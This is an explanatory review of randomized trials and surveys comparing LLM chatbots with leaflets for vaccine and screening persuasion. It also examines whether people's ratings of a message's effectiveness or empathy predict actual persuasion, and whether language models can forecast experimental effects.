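A far larger trial makes it less likely that chatbots are much worse than leaflets at promoting the HPV vaccine. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet, and whose intention to vaccinate was below 75 out of 100. In October 2025, researchers assigned them to read a CDC brochure, have a brief conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to persuade them to vaccinate, or talk with the same model about an unrelated topic.

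Compared with the unrelated conversation, the persuasive chatbot conversation raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbot's effect was about 2 points larger in each case, but neither difference was significant. The reported p-values imply confidence intervals that range from the chatbot doing roughly 1 point worse than the brochure to 5 points better. The results of the Pennsylvania HPV trial, by comparison, were compatible with the chatbot doing 7 points worse than the leaflet.

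The averages may hide a difference in who responds. In an unplanned analysis, the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce very large increases, such as 30 points or more. If that holds up, a chatbot might be worth offering to a minority of people even if it is no better on average. Dropout was no higher with the chatbot (12%) than with the brochure (14%). The trial's abstract includes no empathy ratings, so it provides evidence only about persuasion.

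### When behaviour changes and attitudes don't

A Chinese trial of a vaccine chatbot found almost the reverse of the gap. More parents with access to the chatbot took a step towards vaccination, but their attitudes barely changed. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou and colleagues (2025) assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either two weeks of chatbot access or usual care, which was the existing local vaccine promotion. They analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls in those classes.

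The chatbot arm's lead in vaccinations booked or received (7.1% against 1.8%) came mostly from bookings. After two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot arm and one under usual care had received the vaccine. Nearly half of the parents in the chatbot arm had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18% under usual care. Yet changes in willingness to vaccinate and confidence in the vaccine didn't differ detectably between the two arms, and willingness fell slightly in both.

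One reason may be that these parents needed little persuading. About 74% of those in the chatbot arm were willing to vaccinate at the start, whereas the parents in the Pennsylvania trial began at 28 out of 100 on that trial's scale. The Chinese parents faced other obstacles, since most had to pay for the vaccine themselves and the version they preferred was in short supply. A chatbot can lead willing parents to book, without changing their minds, by telling them where to go and what the vaccine costs.

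Parents in the chatbot arm also got regular reminders about the chatbot, which may have helped. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone could have raised interest in vaccination. Parents under usual care got neither reminders like these nor a new leaflet, so the trial can't show whether a leaflet with regular reminders would have worked as well.

Empathy ratings weren't among the trial's main outcomes, but one comparison hints that style may have had an effect. Parents could talk to a chatbot presented as a vaccine expert or as a nurse, and the researchers describe the nurse's language as simpler and more conversational. Among parents who tried the nurse, 9.6% booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. However, parents chose which chatbot to use, and the first group includes those who used both, so that group may have been keener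 on vaccination to begin with.

### Older chatbots and different comparisons

Many earlier studies tested chatbots that were much less capable of conversation. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, found only six distinct vaccine chatbots. Two were simulations run by a person, and only one could generate its own replies. Results for these systems are a poor guide to what a large language model can do, though some of the experiments used informative comparisons.

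*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Hong Kong with 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers tried to give both arms the same amount of material. One arm took five weekly one-hour lessons, each including a motivational-interviewing chatbot that followed a structured algorithm. The other received weekly links to government web pages on similar topics. Both arms had to answer quiz questions every week.

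The arms didn't differ significantly on vaccine hesitancy, the trial's main outcome. Straight after the programme, the chatbot arm scored higher on how ready people felt to be vaccinated (d = 0.52) and how much they trusted the government's information (d = 0.54). The readiness result came from a single question, and the researchers removed outlying scores before the analysis, which is a reason for caution with so few participants. People in the chatbot arm completed 76% of their required sessions, compared with 89% in the web-link arm, despite messages and phone calls encouraging them to continue.

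Altay and colleagues studied a chatbot that answered common objections to COVID-19 vaccines. The share of its users who didn't intend to be vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* describes a British experiment in which two groups read dialogues about the vaccine, but only one could choose what to read about. Across both groups, refusal fell from 53% to 44%, a drop similar to the one with Altay's chatbot. Choice made no detectable difference, and refusals fell by more in the group without it (from 189 people to 150, compared with 194 to 167). Comparing drops between separate experiments is risky, especially as the British participants started out more opposed, but the result doesn't support the idea that control over the conversation persuades people.

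In studies of HeartBot, a chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks by text message, ratings and outcomes moved together. *Human-Delivered Conversation Versus AI Chatbot Conversation in Increasing Heart Attack Knowledge* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 women who texted with HeartBot and 171 who texted with a nurse. The nurse's group rated the messages more effective (6.35 out of 7, against 5.66 in the HeartBot group) and gained more confidence. The share who felt at least somewhat sure they could recognize a heart attack rose from 45% to 95% with the nurse and from 39% to 66% with HeartBot.

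This agreement is weak evidence that ratings track outcomes. Kim and colleagues did not assign the women at random, and every one of the nurse's conversations was longer than any of HeartBot's. The nurse covered three extra topics over two sessions, so the women may have learned more, and rated the messages higher, simply because there was more to read. HeartBot sent scripted replies, and neither group read a leaflet. The scores for how human the messages seemed are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes higher scores as more artificial in its methods but treats them as more human in its results. (An earlier report, *AI HeartBot to Increase Women's Awareness and Knowledge of Heart Attacks*, also covers 92 women recruited over the same months, so it is probably not a separate piece of evidence.)

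### Do the comparison, the exposure time or the timing explain the results?

A chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. Two of the trials compared a chatbot with both a weak control and a static health message, so the comparison can change while everything else stays the same. The weak control was the story in the colorectal trial and the unrelated AI conversation in the larger HPV trial. All figures are points on a 0 to 100 intention scale.

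| Intention | Chatbot compared with weak control | Static message compared with weak control | Chatbot compared with static message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test | +13.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
| Colonoscopy | +4.6 | +5.3 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| HPV vaccine, sons | +9.7 | +8.0 | +1.7 (not significant) |
| HPV vaccine, daughters | +7.7 | +5.5 | +2.2 (not significant) |

The chatbot beats a weak control every time. When the control is an expert page or a brochure, more than half of the chatbot's apparent benefit disappears in every row, and only the stool-test advantage is still clear. The Pennsylvania HPV trial fits this pattern, since its chatbots did better than no message but no better than the leaflets, which Sehgal and colleagues call a "strong control". Weak controls could therefore explain much of the apparent disagreement between trials that favour chatbots and trials that don't. They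 can also hide the gap between ratings and persuasion, because a trial that tests a pleasant chatbot against nothing will usually find both high ratings and a rise in intentions, which makes the two seem linked.

There is less evidence that exposure time explains the gap. Chatbot users in the colorectal trial spent three extra minutes without a detectable gain over the single message. Five weeks of lessons in Hong Kong did not clearly reduce hesitancy compared with web links. Parents in the Chinese trial typically logged in only once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum in the Pennsylvania trials. Within the chatbot arm, parents who used it for more than 9.2 minutes were somewhat more likely to book or obtain a vaccination (8.7%, against 5.8%). That difference could be due to chance, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were real, because keener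 parents probably ask more questions. None of these trials randomly assigned people to shorter or longer use of the same chatbot, as a proper test would.

The minimum reading time may make static messages look more effective than they are, as the HPV researchers acknowledged. People who read the expert page on screening stayed only 37 seconds beyond the required three minutes, and people who read the story stayed about as long. Chatbot users stayed more than three and a half minutes beyond the minimum. If a chatbot's extra empathy helps keep people in the conversation long enough to hear the argument, these trials remove that advantage by setting a minimum time.

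Measuring effects immediately probably inflates them, but that doesn't easily explain why results differ between trials. Both large comparisons with HPV leaflets measured intentions shortly after the message, as did the colorectal trial, and their results still varied. The Chinese trial found a substantial difference in bookings after two weeks, but it also had one of the weakest comparisons. In the Pennsylvania HPV trial, which used the same comparison throughout, the chatbots' effects were no longer detectable after 15 days. The colorectal trial had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether its stool-test advantage would have lasted 15 days.

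Some of the next trials will leave the same uncertainty. *Short-Term Efficacy of the Artificial Intelligence HeartBot II in Increasing Awareness* describes a planned 12-week randomized trial of a new version of HeartBot with 200 women. The control group will be on a waiting list, so the trial can show whether the app teaches people anything, but not whether a booklet would teach them as much. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a more demanding plan to test an HPV chatbot against a standard CDC pamphlet with parents across the United States, and then run a second trial in clinical settings in Baltimore, including pediatricians' offices.

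## How well do people's ratings predict which message will persuade?

Each chatbot trial compared too few health messages to show whether the higher-rated message is usually more persuasive. Communication researchers were debating this question before large language models arrived, often using evidence from anti-smoking adverts. Much of the praise for AI-written health messages depends on whether ratings predict persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment in which people rated vaccine messages by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as more effective than messages from doctors and the CDC. In another experiment, people rated AI-written anti-vaping messages higher than tweets written by humans.

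### The correlation that supports ratings

Researchers who use ratings to choose messages often cite a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, people's ratings of a message's effectiveness had a correlation of .41 with their attitudes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship. At .41, ratings account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes.

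That figure is Dillard, Weber and Vail's estimate of what the correlation would be with error-free measures. Short questionnaires measure opinions imprecisely, which weakens correlations, so the correlation in the raw scores would be lower. An attitude is also different from a change in attitude, since someone who has always favoured vaccination will report a favourable attitude after reading almost any leaflet.

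The three researchers concluded that ratings are valuable while a team is preparing a campaign, and when persuasion is difficult or impossible to measure. They left open whether high ratings cause persuasion and whether people's judgements are biased.

### How often does the higher-rated message win?

In a 2018 review, Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, collected 151 comparisons between pairs of messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of the comparisons (about 88), which O'Keefe reported was not significantly different from chance.

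If the 151 comparisons were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may contain some information about which message will win, but even at the top of that range, choosing the higher-rated message would be wrong about one time in three. O'Keefe also compared how messages ranked on ratings and on persuasion within each of 35 studies. The average correlation between the two rankings was −.05, practically zero.

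The 58% hit rate probably understates how useful ratings are to a campaign team. Some pairs of messages must have been about equally persuasive, so which one came out ahead in a study was a matter of chance. Even a perfect judge of persuasion would get some of those pairs "wrong". It's hard to say how much the hit rate understates the value of ratings without knowing how large the real differences in persuasiveness were.

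By the same count, ratings on the effectiveness scale put all three pairs of messages in the Pennsylvania HPV trial in the right order, and two of the three pairs for each test in the colorectal trial, though several of those differences could be due to chance. O'Keefe's review covers ratings of effectiveness. People rating empathy aren't asked about persuasion, so there is no obvious reason to expect their ratings to predict it better.

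### How can both findings be true?

The correlation of .41 and the hit rate of 58% describe different things, as an invented example shows. Three people read a leaflet and three talk to a chatbot. Afterwards, each rates the message from 1 to 5, and researchers record how much their intention score has risen.

| Format | Ratings | Average rating | Rise in intention (points) | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
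| Leaflet | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| Chatbot | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 |

Within each format, the people who gave higher ratings changed their intentions more. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and change in intention is about .45, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. But the chatbot has the higher average rating, while the leaflet raises intention by two points more per person. A manager who knew only the correlation and the average ratings would choose the chatbot, the less persuasive format.

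To calculate the correlation, we multiply each person's distance from the overall average rating (3.5) by their distance from the overall average rise (13). The six products add up to 5. Dividing by 11, which reflects how widely both sets of scores are spread, gives .45. Differences among people who received the same format contribute +8 to the total of 5, and the difference between the formats contributes −3. The correlation is positive because the +8 is larger, but only the −3 is relevant to choosing a format.

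In real trials, too, people tend to differ from one another much more than messages do. In the colorectal trial, people's final stool-test intentions typically differed by about 21 points from what their starting scores predicted, while the chatbot and expert-page groups ended only 6 points apart. A correlation across individuals in such a trial would mostly reflect differences among readers.

A correlation between people's ratings of a message and their own responses to it doesn't show that ratings can identify the better message. To show that, researchers need to compare messages' average ratings with their average effects. O'Keefe made this argument about the correlational evidence in 2020, and *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (2024) extended it to communication research in general. In one of O'Keefe's invented data sets, the correlation across individuals is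 .90, yet ranking the three messages by average rating gives exactly the opposite order from ranking them by average effect.

This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within subgroups disappears or reverses when a researcher combines them. O'Keefe points out that the two differ, because Simpson's paradox involves comparing correlations among individuals across different sets of people, whereas here the researcher keeps the same data and switches from comparing people to comparing messages.

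The numbers in these examples are invented, and they show only that ratings and persuasion can diverge, not that they must. O'Keefe also cites real cases. In research on charity appeals published in 2022, J. Xu found that people who felt more shame had stronger intentions to donate, but appeals that aroused more shame did not produce stronger intentions than appeals that aroused less.

The same objection applies to using intentions in place of behaviour, but the evidence from comparing messages is much more encouraging. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), O'Keefe examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

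A health agency that can't wait for vaccination records can therefore learn more by comparing people's intentions in a randomized trial than by comparing their ratings of the messages. The 317 studies suggest that the message that produces stronger intentions usually has the larger effect on behaviour too.

### The defence of ratings

O'Keefe's 2018 review drew several replies that year. Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. Some campaigns whose teams relied on ratings have worked, which gives this argument some support, but a successful campaign doesn't show that the adverts its planners rejected would have done worse.

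Seth Noar and colleagues reviewed six studies that asked people to rate anti-smoking messages and then followed up with them. People's ratings predicted their later intentions to quit (an average correlation of .26) and their later attempts or success in quitting (.20). The ratings came before the outcomes, which avoids one weakness of a single survey. But the studies still compare people who gave higher ratings with people who gave lower ones, rather than one message with another.

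Noar (2023) reports similar evidence for a three-item scale designed for young people. Those who gave higher ratings to adverts against vaping and smoking had more negative attitudes to vaping and smoking and were less open to trying them, with correlations from −.14 to −.37. A single item did about as well as all three. The paper recommends using such scales to develop and select adverts, a use that O'Keefe disputes.

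Better questions might make ratings more predictive of persuasion. Baig (2021) separates items about the message from items about its effect on the rater, such as "This ad makes me want to quit smoking." Items like this seem more likely to track persuasion because they mention the behaviour the advert is meant to change.

An experiment with vaping adverts from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some support to this idea but also shows its limits. When researchers analysed both sorts of rating together, only people's ratings of the effect on themselves predicted their intentions to vape. Although these ratings predicted individuals' intentions, the adverts made no detectable difference to the average, which was 1.59 among people who saw them and 1.58 in the control group. Intentions were already low, so the adverts had little room to reduce them.

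The best evidence that ratings predict persuasion comes from a randomized trial. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either control videos or adverts from The Real Cost, the FDA's vaping-prevention campaign. Over three weeks, the adolescents watched three videos at each of three visits and returned for a fourth survey. The adverts received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who saw the adverts were less susceptible to vaping at the last. First-visit ratings also predicted individuals' susceptibility at all four visits.

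This trial partly meets O'Keefe's demand, because the researchers compared two sets of videos and the higher-rated set was more effective. But it adds only one comparison to O'Keefe's 151, and its result was easy to predict, since a national campaign's adverts ought to beat control videos. Campaign teams usually have to choose between drafts that are all serious attempts to persuade. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), which used ratings to measure the persuasiveness of tailored adverts, cites the trial as evidence against the critics, but one comparison is too little evidence to answer them.

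Ma and colleagues also found that, in their statistical model, the adverts' whole effect on susceptibility passed through people's ratings of how the adverts affected them (full mediation). In O'Keefe's view, an analysis like this can help explain an established difference between two messages. It doesn't show that ratings would identify the better message in another pair.

### Do high ratings cause persuasion?

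Even for a single message, a correlation between ratings and persuasion does not show which causes the other. Readers might be persuaded because a leaflet seems convincing, or they might decide it was convincing after noticing that they had changed their minds. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007) tested both possibilities in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, using two sets of data on frightening health messages, from 202 and 204 people. They compared a statistical model in which ratings led to persuasion with one in which persuasion led to ratings, and the first fitted the data better.

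Two further studies, of 140 and 237 people, used 13 public service announcements in total and had the same result. So did an experiment with 119 people and two announcements. Dillard, Shen and Vail concluded that researchers may treat ratings as a cause of persuasion, at least under the conditions in which campaign teams test drafts.

Their consistency is some evidence, but even when a model fits better than its reverse, ratings and persuasion could still share a common cause. O'Keefe suggests that this cause may be how ready someone already is to change. For example, a smoker who has set a date for quitting might find an anti-smoking advert more convincing than a smoker who doesn't intend to quit, and also be more likely to have quit six months later. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advert influenced neither of them.

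Several findings fit this account. In a 2013 study of HPV vaccine messages by James Dillard, who co-wrote both 2007 papers, people who had already had the vaccine rated the messages more positively than people who hadn't. The messages can't have caused those earlier vaccinations. Similarly, people who had taken an HIV test in the past year gave higher ratings to messages recommending one.

Random assignment in the vaping trial made the two groups about equally ready to avoid vaping, so the difference between their average ratings must have come mostly from the videos. Readiness better explains why two people rate the same advert differently, and most of the correlational evidence consists of such differences.

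### What does an average rating mean?

Campaign teams may also take an average rating of four out of five as a sign that a leaflet is good enough to print. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* (2016) tested how far such averages can be trusted, using messages that recommended colorectal cancer screening. Among the 195 participants, people under 50, who were not the intended audience, gave lower ratings than older people did. Ratings were also lowest when participants were asked how effective the messages were for themselves, higher when asked about people over 50, and highest when asked about people in general.

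The same message can get a decent or a mediocre average rating depending on who rates it and whom the question mentions. This can happen even when ratings correlate strongly with attitudes. If every participant's rating went up by one point, the average would rise by one point but the correlation would stay the same.

Even in a randomized trial, people rating a chatbot and people rating a leaflet may have different audiences in mind. A leaflet addresses everybody, so its readers might judge its effect on the general public, while chatbot users might think mainly about their own conversation. If the upward bias found in the 2016 study also applies here, it would raise the leaflet's ratings relative to the chatbot's. Asking both groups how much the message affected them personally would make the ratings easier to compare.

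### The WHO's Florence chatbot

A recent survey of health chatbot users shows how much an association can leave unsettled. In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) analysed answers from 416 Americans who had used Florence, a chatbot that the World Health Organization presents as a digital health worker. The survey company Dynata collected the answers in early 2023, so they concern a much older chatbot than those available today.

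Respondents read an introduction to Florence and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes, covering three standard questions about COVID-19 vaccines. They then rated Florence's competence and their emotional connection with it. The questions on emotional connection were about whether Florence cared about them and seemed to understand them, which is close to empathy as measured in the HPV trial. In the same session, respondents rated how well the WHO listens to the public and how willing they were to have a COVID-19 vaccine or booster.

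People who felt more connected to Florence thought better of the WHO as a listener (standardized coefficient 0.38), and people who thought better of the WHO were more willing to be vaccinated (0.55). Multiplying the coefficients gives about 0.21, so in this model someone one standard deviation above average on emotional connection would be about a fifth of a standard deviation above average on vaccination intention, through their opinion of the WHO.

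These opinions were related but distinct among the people surveyed. A model that treated every answer as a sign of one general attitude fitted the data much worse than one with separate attitudes. The link between opinions of the WHO and vaccination intention remained, at 0.51, after Lan and colleagues adjusted for age and previous vaccination.

The study can't show that Florence changed anyone's intentions. Someone who already trusted the WHO and wanted a booster might well have rated Florence, the WHO and the vaccine highly. The researchers didn't measure trust in the WHO or attitudes to vaccination before the conversation, so they couldn't adjust for either. The study also had no comparison group, and the associations could have looked much the same if Florence had persuaded nobody.

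The survey also can't show that a more caring chatbot would do better. All 416 people used Florence, so the data cover only one message and can't be used to answer O'Keefe's question about which of two messages is more persuasive. Lan and colleagues describe their results as associations and call for trials that measure trust beforehand and randomly assign people to different communication styles.

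Two other features make the result harder to apply. Only 455 of the 1,993 people who said they used chatbots at least sometimes remained after three attention checks. Two of the checks asked about the vaccine information that Florence gave, so people who paid little attention to Florence are largely missing from the sample. The intention questions also combined two decisions, because 67 respondents had never had a COVID-19 vaccine and the other 349 would have been considering another dose.

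### Can experts or language models predict persuasion?

People whose job is to persuade don't seem much better than the public at predicting which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political professionals and members of the public which of 172 political texts would be more effective. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Health professionals might do better with health messages, but the result is close to what O'Keefe found for audience ratings.

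Researchers have also tried language models, sometimes to predict the ratings themselves. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young adult smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. They gave a model a smoker's profile and seven of that person's ratings, and asked it to predict the other three. The best models predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, compared with 39% at most for models without the person's earlier ratings.

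The improvement came largely from using the same smoker's ratings of other messages, which fits O'Keefe's suggestion that ratings reveal a good deal about the rater. Han and colleagues justify predicting ratings by citing Noar's evidence that ratings are associated with later intentions and quitting. An app that used these predictions would send each smoker the messages they would probably rate highly, but there would be no direct evidence that those messages were better at getting people to quit.

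Predicting the results of randomized experiments is a more relevant test. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues took 70 survey experiments with 469 effects, had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer in each arm, and compared the arms. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, but they were consistently too large. The correlations were also high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff.

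The model predicted effects better than ratings do, but its task was easier. Across the 70 different experiments, some treatments had large effects and others almost none, whereas a health agency usually chooses between similar messages on one subject. Megastudies, which test many interventions against the same outcome, are closer to the agency's problem. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the model's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled predictions.

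*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) also reports small forecasting errors. Language models read researchers' plans for economic studies and predicted 3,068 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. But many effects in such studies may be small. If so, a forecaster who always guesses near zero can have small errors without knowing which of two programmes works better.

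Other tests from 2026 are less favourable. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that models could rewrite news to make readers more receptive to the other political side's coverage, but overestimated how well their rewriting would work. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), models simulated people's responses to 11 climate messages. Their predictions for individuals were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 points for a simple regression on demographic data. The distinction between people and messages applies to simulated people too, because realistic individual answers are not evidence that a model can estimate what the messages change.

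*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models with additional training against two randomized trials of interventions ranging from information to cash payments. The models did not reproduce the interventions' effects on behaviour. Adding their simulated participants to a small human sample made the estimates no more precise than a regression on four items did.

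## Why might a message that feels more empathetic persuade no better?

People's ratings only weakly predict which message will persuade, so a chatbot that feels more empathetic than a leaflet won't necessarily change more minds. That doesn't explain why the default chatbot in the HPV trial failed to do so. There are at least six possible reasons, more than one of which may be right, and they call for different remedies. For example, better instructions might help if the chatbot gave parents too few facts, but they wouldn't help a parent who can't get an appointment.

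### Less room for facts

A chatbot that uses part of its reply to acknowledge worries and invite questions has less room for information. If parents are persuaded by information, the message with the most information should persuade the most, whatever they think of its tone.

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, a revised preprint of the HPV trial, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) report the length of each message. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score how heavily each sentence used each of 23 persuasive strategies. The scale seems to run from 0 (not used) to 3 (high), though one table gives the maximum as 4.

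| | Leaflets | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 589 to 680 | 821 | 373 |
| Words per reply | n/a | 151 | 48 |
| Evidence-based information | 2.07 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Focus on cancer prevention | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Empathy and understanding | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Active listening | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The conversational chatbot wrote the least and persuaded the least, as this explanation predicts. But the default chatbot wrote more words than any of the leaflets contained and was no more persuasive than they were, so word count alone doesn't fully explain the results.

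The leaflets had more content per sentence, scoring nearly twice as high as the chatbots for evidence and more than twice as high for cancer prevention. Multiplying the evidence score by the number of words gives a rough total of 1,300 for a mid-length leaflet, 930 for the default chatbot and 410 for the conversational one. Average intentions to vaccinate followed the same order. This is only a hint, because it rests on three messages and a crude index.

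A much larger experiment on political issues gives better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI writing at full speed, at about 294 words per reply, to one held to the pace of human debaters. The restricted AI wrote about 55 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the full-speed AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The HPV chatbots differed in a similar way, and the one with short replies trailed the other by 3.7 points in the full sample.

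The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points, even though the AI seemed more human. A long, detailed reply can feel more attentive than a short, chatty one, which may help explain why an HPV chatbot instructed to be conversational seemed less empathetic.

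Hackenburg and colleagues changed the speed and length of the replies along with the number of claims, so the experiment can't show that the claims themselves made the replies persuasive. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The amount of information could also explain why chatbots beat some static messages and only match others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static AI-written message of only 200 words. The HPV leaflets were about three times that length.

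### Different yardsticks

People don't expect much sympathy from a leaflet, so a parent who gives one three out of five for empathy may mean that it was fairly kind for a leaflet. The same parent might hold a chatbot to a higher standard, because it replies to what people tell it, or to a lower one, because it is a machine. If people judge the two by different standards, some of the difference in ratings comes from their expectations, and there's no reason for that part to affect what they intend to do.

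In the HPV trial, parents rated the leaflets and the conversational chatbot about equally empathetic, although the leaflets scored 0.04 for empathetic language and the chatbot scored 0.58. Parents may have rated the leaflets generously or the chatbot harshly. They may also not need phrases such as "I understand" to feel that a text was written with their child's interests in mind, and clear facts about cancer may be enough.

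Expectations about chatbots can't fully explain the higher empathy ratings. In the colorectal trial, Sehgal and colleagues left both static texts unattributed, and readers still rated the AI-written one 0.55 points higher for empathy, so something in the writing itself must have made a difference.

The obvious test is to show people identical words under different labels, then measure empathy ratings and persuasion. If changing the label shifted the ratings but didn't change persuasion, that would be good evidence that people apply different standards when rating empathy. Neither Pennsylvania trial did this test. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people perceived the AI as human, so the persuasive effect didn't depend on their knowing they were talking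 to a machine.

### Being heard without being answered

When one parent mentioned that their daughter hadn't been offered the HPV vaccine, the default chatbot replied "That's a great question!", though the parent hadn't asked a question, and then advised checking with the school or a doctor. The compliment might make the conversation more pleasant, but only the advice could help the parent get her vaccinated.

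If this is the general pattern, attentive listening should improve people's opinion of the speaker without changing their views on the subject. *Listen for a change?* tested almost exactly this. Professional canvassers spoke by video with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

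Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more thoroughly, but the story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes just as much without it. The researchers followed people up for five weeks. This is strong evidence that being heard can improve an experience without making it more persuasive, though a video call with a person about immigration is very different from a chatbot answering questions about a vaccine.

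In the revised analysis of all 1,297 parents, the leaflets and both HPV chatbots lowered the average importance that parents gave to their reasons for not vaccinating, although the conversational chatbot had not done so in the earlier, smaller sample. So the chatbots must have answered some objections. This fits better with a more modest version of the explanation, that the default chatbot answered objections about as well as the leaflet did and feeling heard added little.

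A human touch may sometimes help. In a Japanese trial of HPV messages for mothers, *Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients' and Mothers' Narratives*, statistics alone raised intentions, and adding the story of a mother whose daughter had cervical cancer raised them slightly further. A patient's story did not have the same advantage. But the mother's story also contains information about what the disease does to a family, so the extra effect may not come from warmth.

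One small study found the opposite pattern. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people used exercise-coaching chatbots with different levels of empathy. They could barely tell the versions apart, but their intention to follow the advice grew faster with the most empathetic version than with the least. The sample, 13 of the 33 people who started, is too small to settle anything.

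### A warm speaker with an obvious aim

Kindness can make people wary when it comes from someone who wants something from them. A parent might agree that the chatbot was sympathetic, but notice that every reply ended up recommending the vaccine and discount everything it said.

Besides calling AI neutral, the HPV researchers told parents that the conversation was meant to show "how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics". A parent who noticed the chatbot's real aim had good reason to feel manipulated. But the leaflets were openly persuasive. American parents read a CDC page titled "Reasons to Get Vaccinated". If an obvious attempt to persuade were enough to put parents off, the page should have put them off at least as much, so this explanation works only if persuasion is especially off-putting when it comes with sympathy.

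Resistance could also lead parents to drop out. In the default chatbot arm, 39 parents opened the survey but never answered the intention question, compared with 9 in the leaflet arm, though technical problems may explain some of the difference.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) shows that people can think well of an attempt at persuasion and still resist it. Participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Overall, AI was then less successful at persuading them, but in a scenario about recommending hotels, the training led people to see the persuasion as more truthful and socially responsible. The training covered more than spotting a persuader's aims, so the study can't show that spotting them caused these results.

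Other evidence suggests that openly asking for something doesn't cancel the benefits of a good conversation. In a fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and donated about 15 pence more on average when the AI asked. To test this explanation for vaccines, researchers could tell a random half of parents beforehand that the chatbot has instructions to change their minds.

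### Obstacles that words can't remove

A parent may like and believe the chatbot but still face a clinic with no appointments or a bill they can't pay. Those obstacles should limit the effect of any message equally, however empathetic it is.

This could explain why no message in the HPV trial detectably increased vaccinations. It explains less well why the default chatbot and the leaflets tied on intention. In the full sample, both raised parents' intentions by 12 or 13 points compared with no message, so those intentions could be changed. They also had room to rise further, since the average after reading a leaflet was only 43 out of 100.

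It's hard to tell how much practical obstacles mattered to these parents, because the list of 13 reasons for not vaccinating didn't include cost or the difficulty of getting an appointment. Parents could have entered those only under "other". The researchers took the list from an American survey, keeping the reasons that more than 1% of parents had endorsed. Among the listed reasons, parents gave their child's fear an average importance of only 28 out of 100, compared with 70 for side effects, which leaflets and chatbots can at least discuss.

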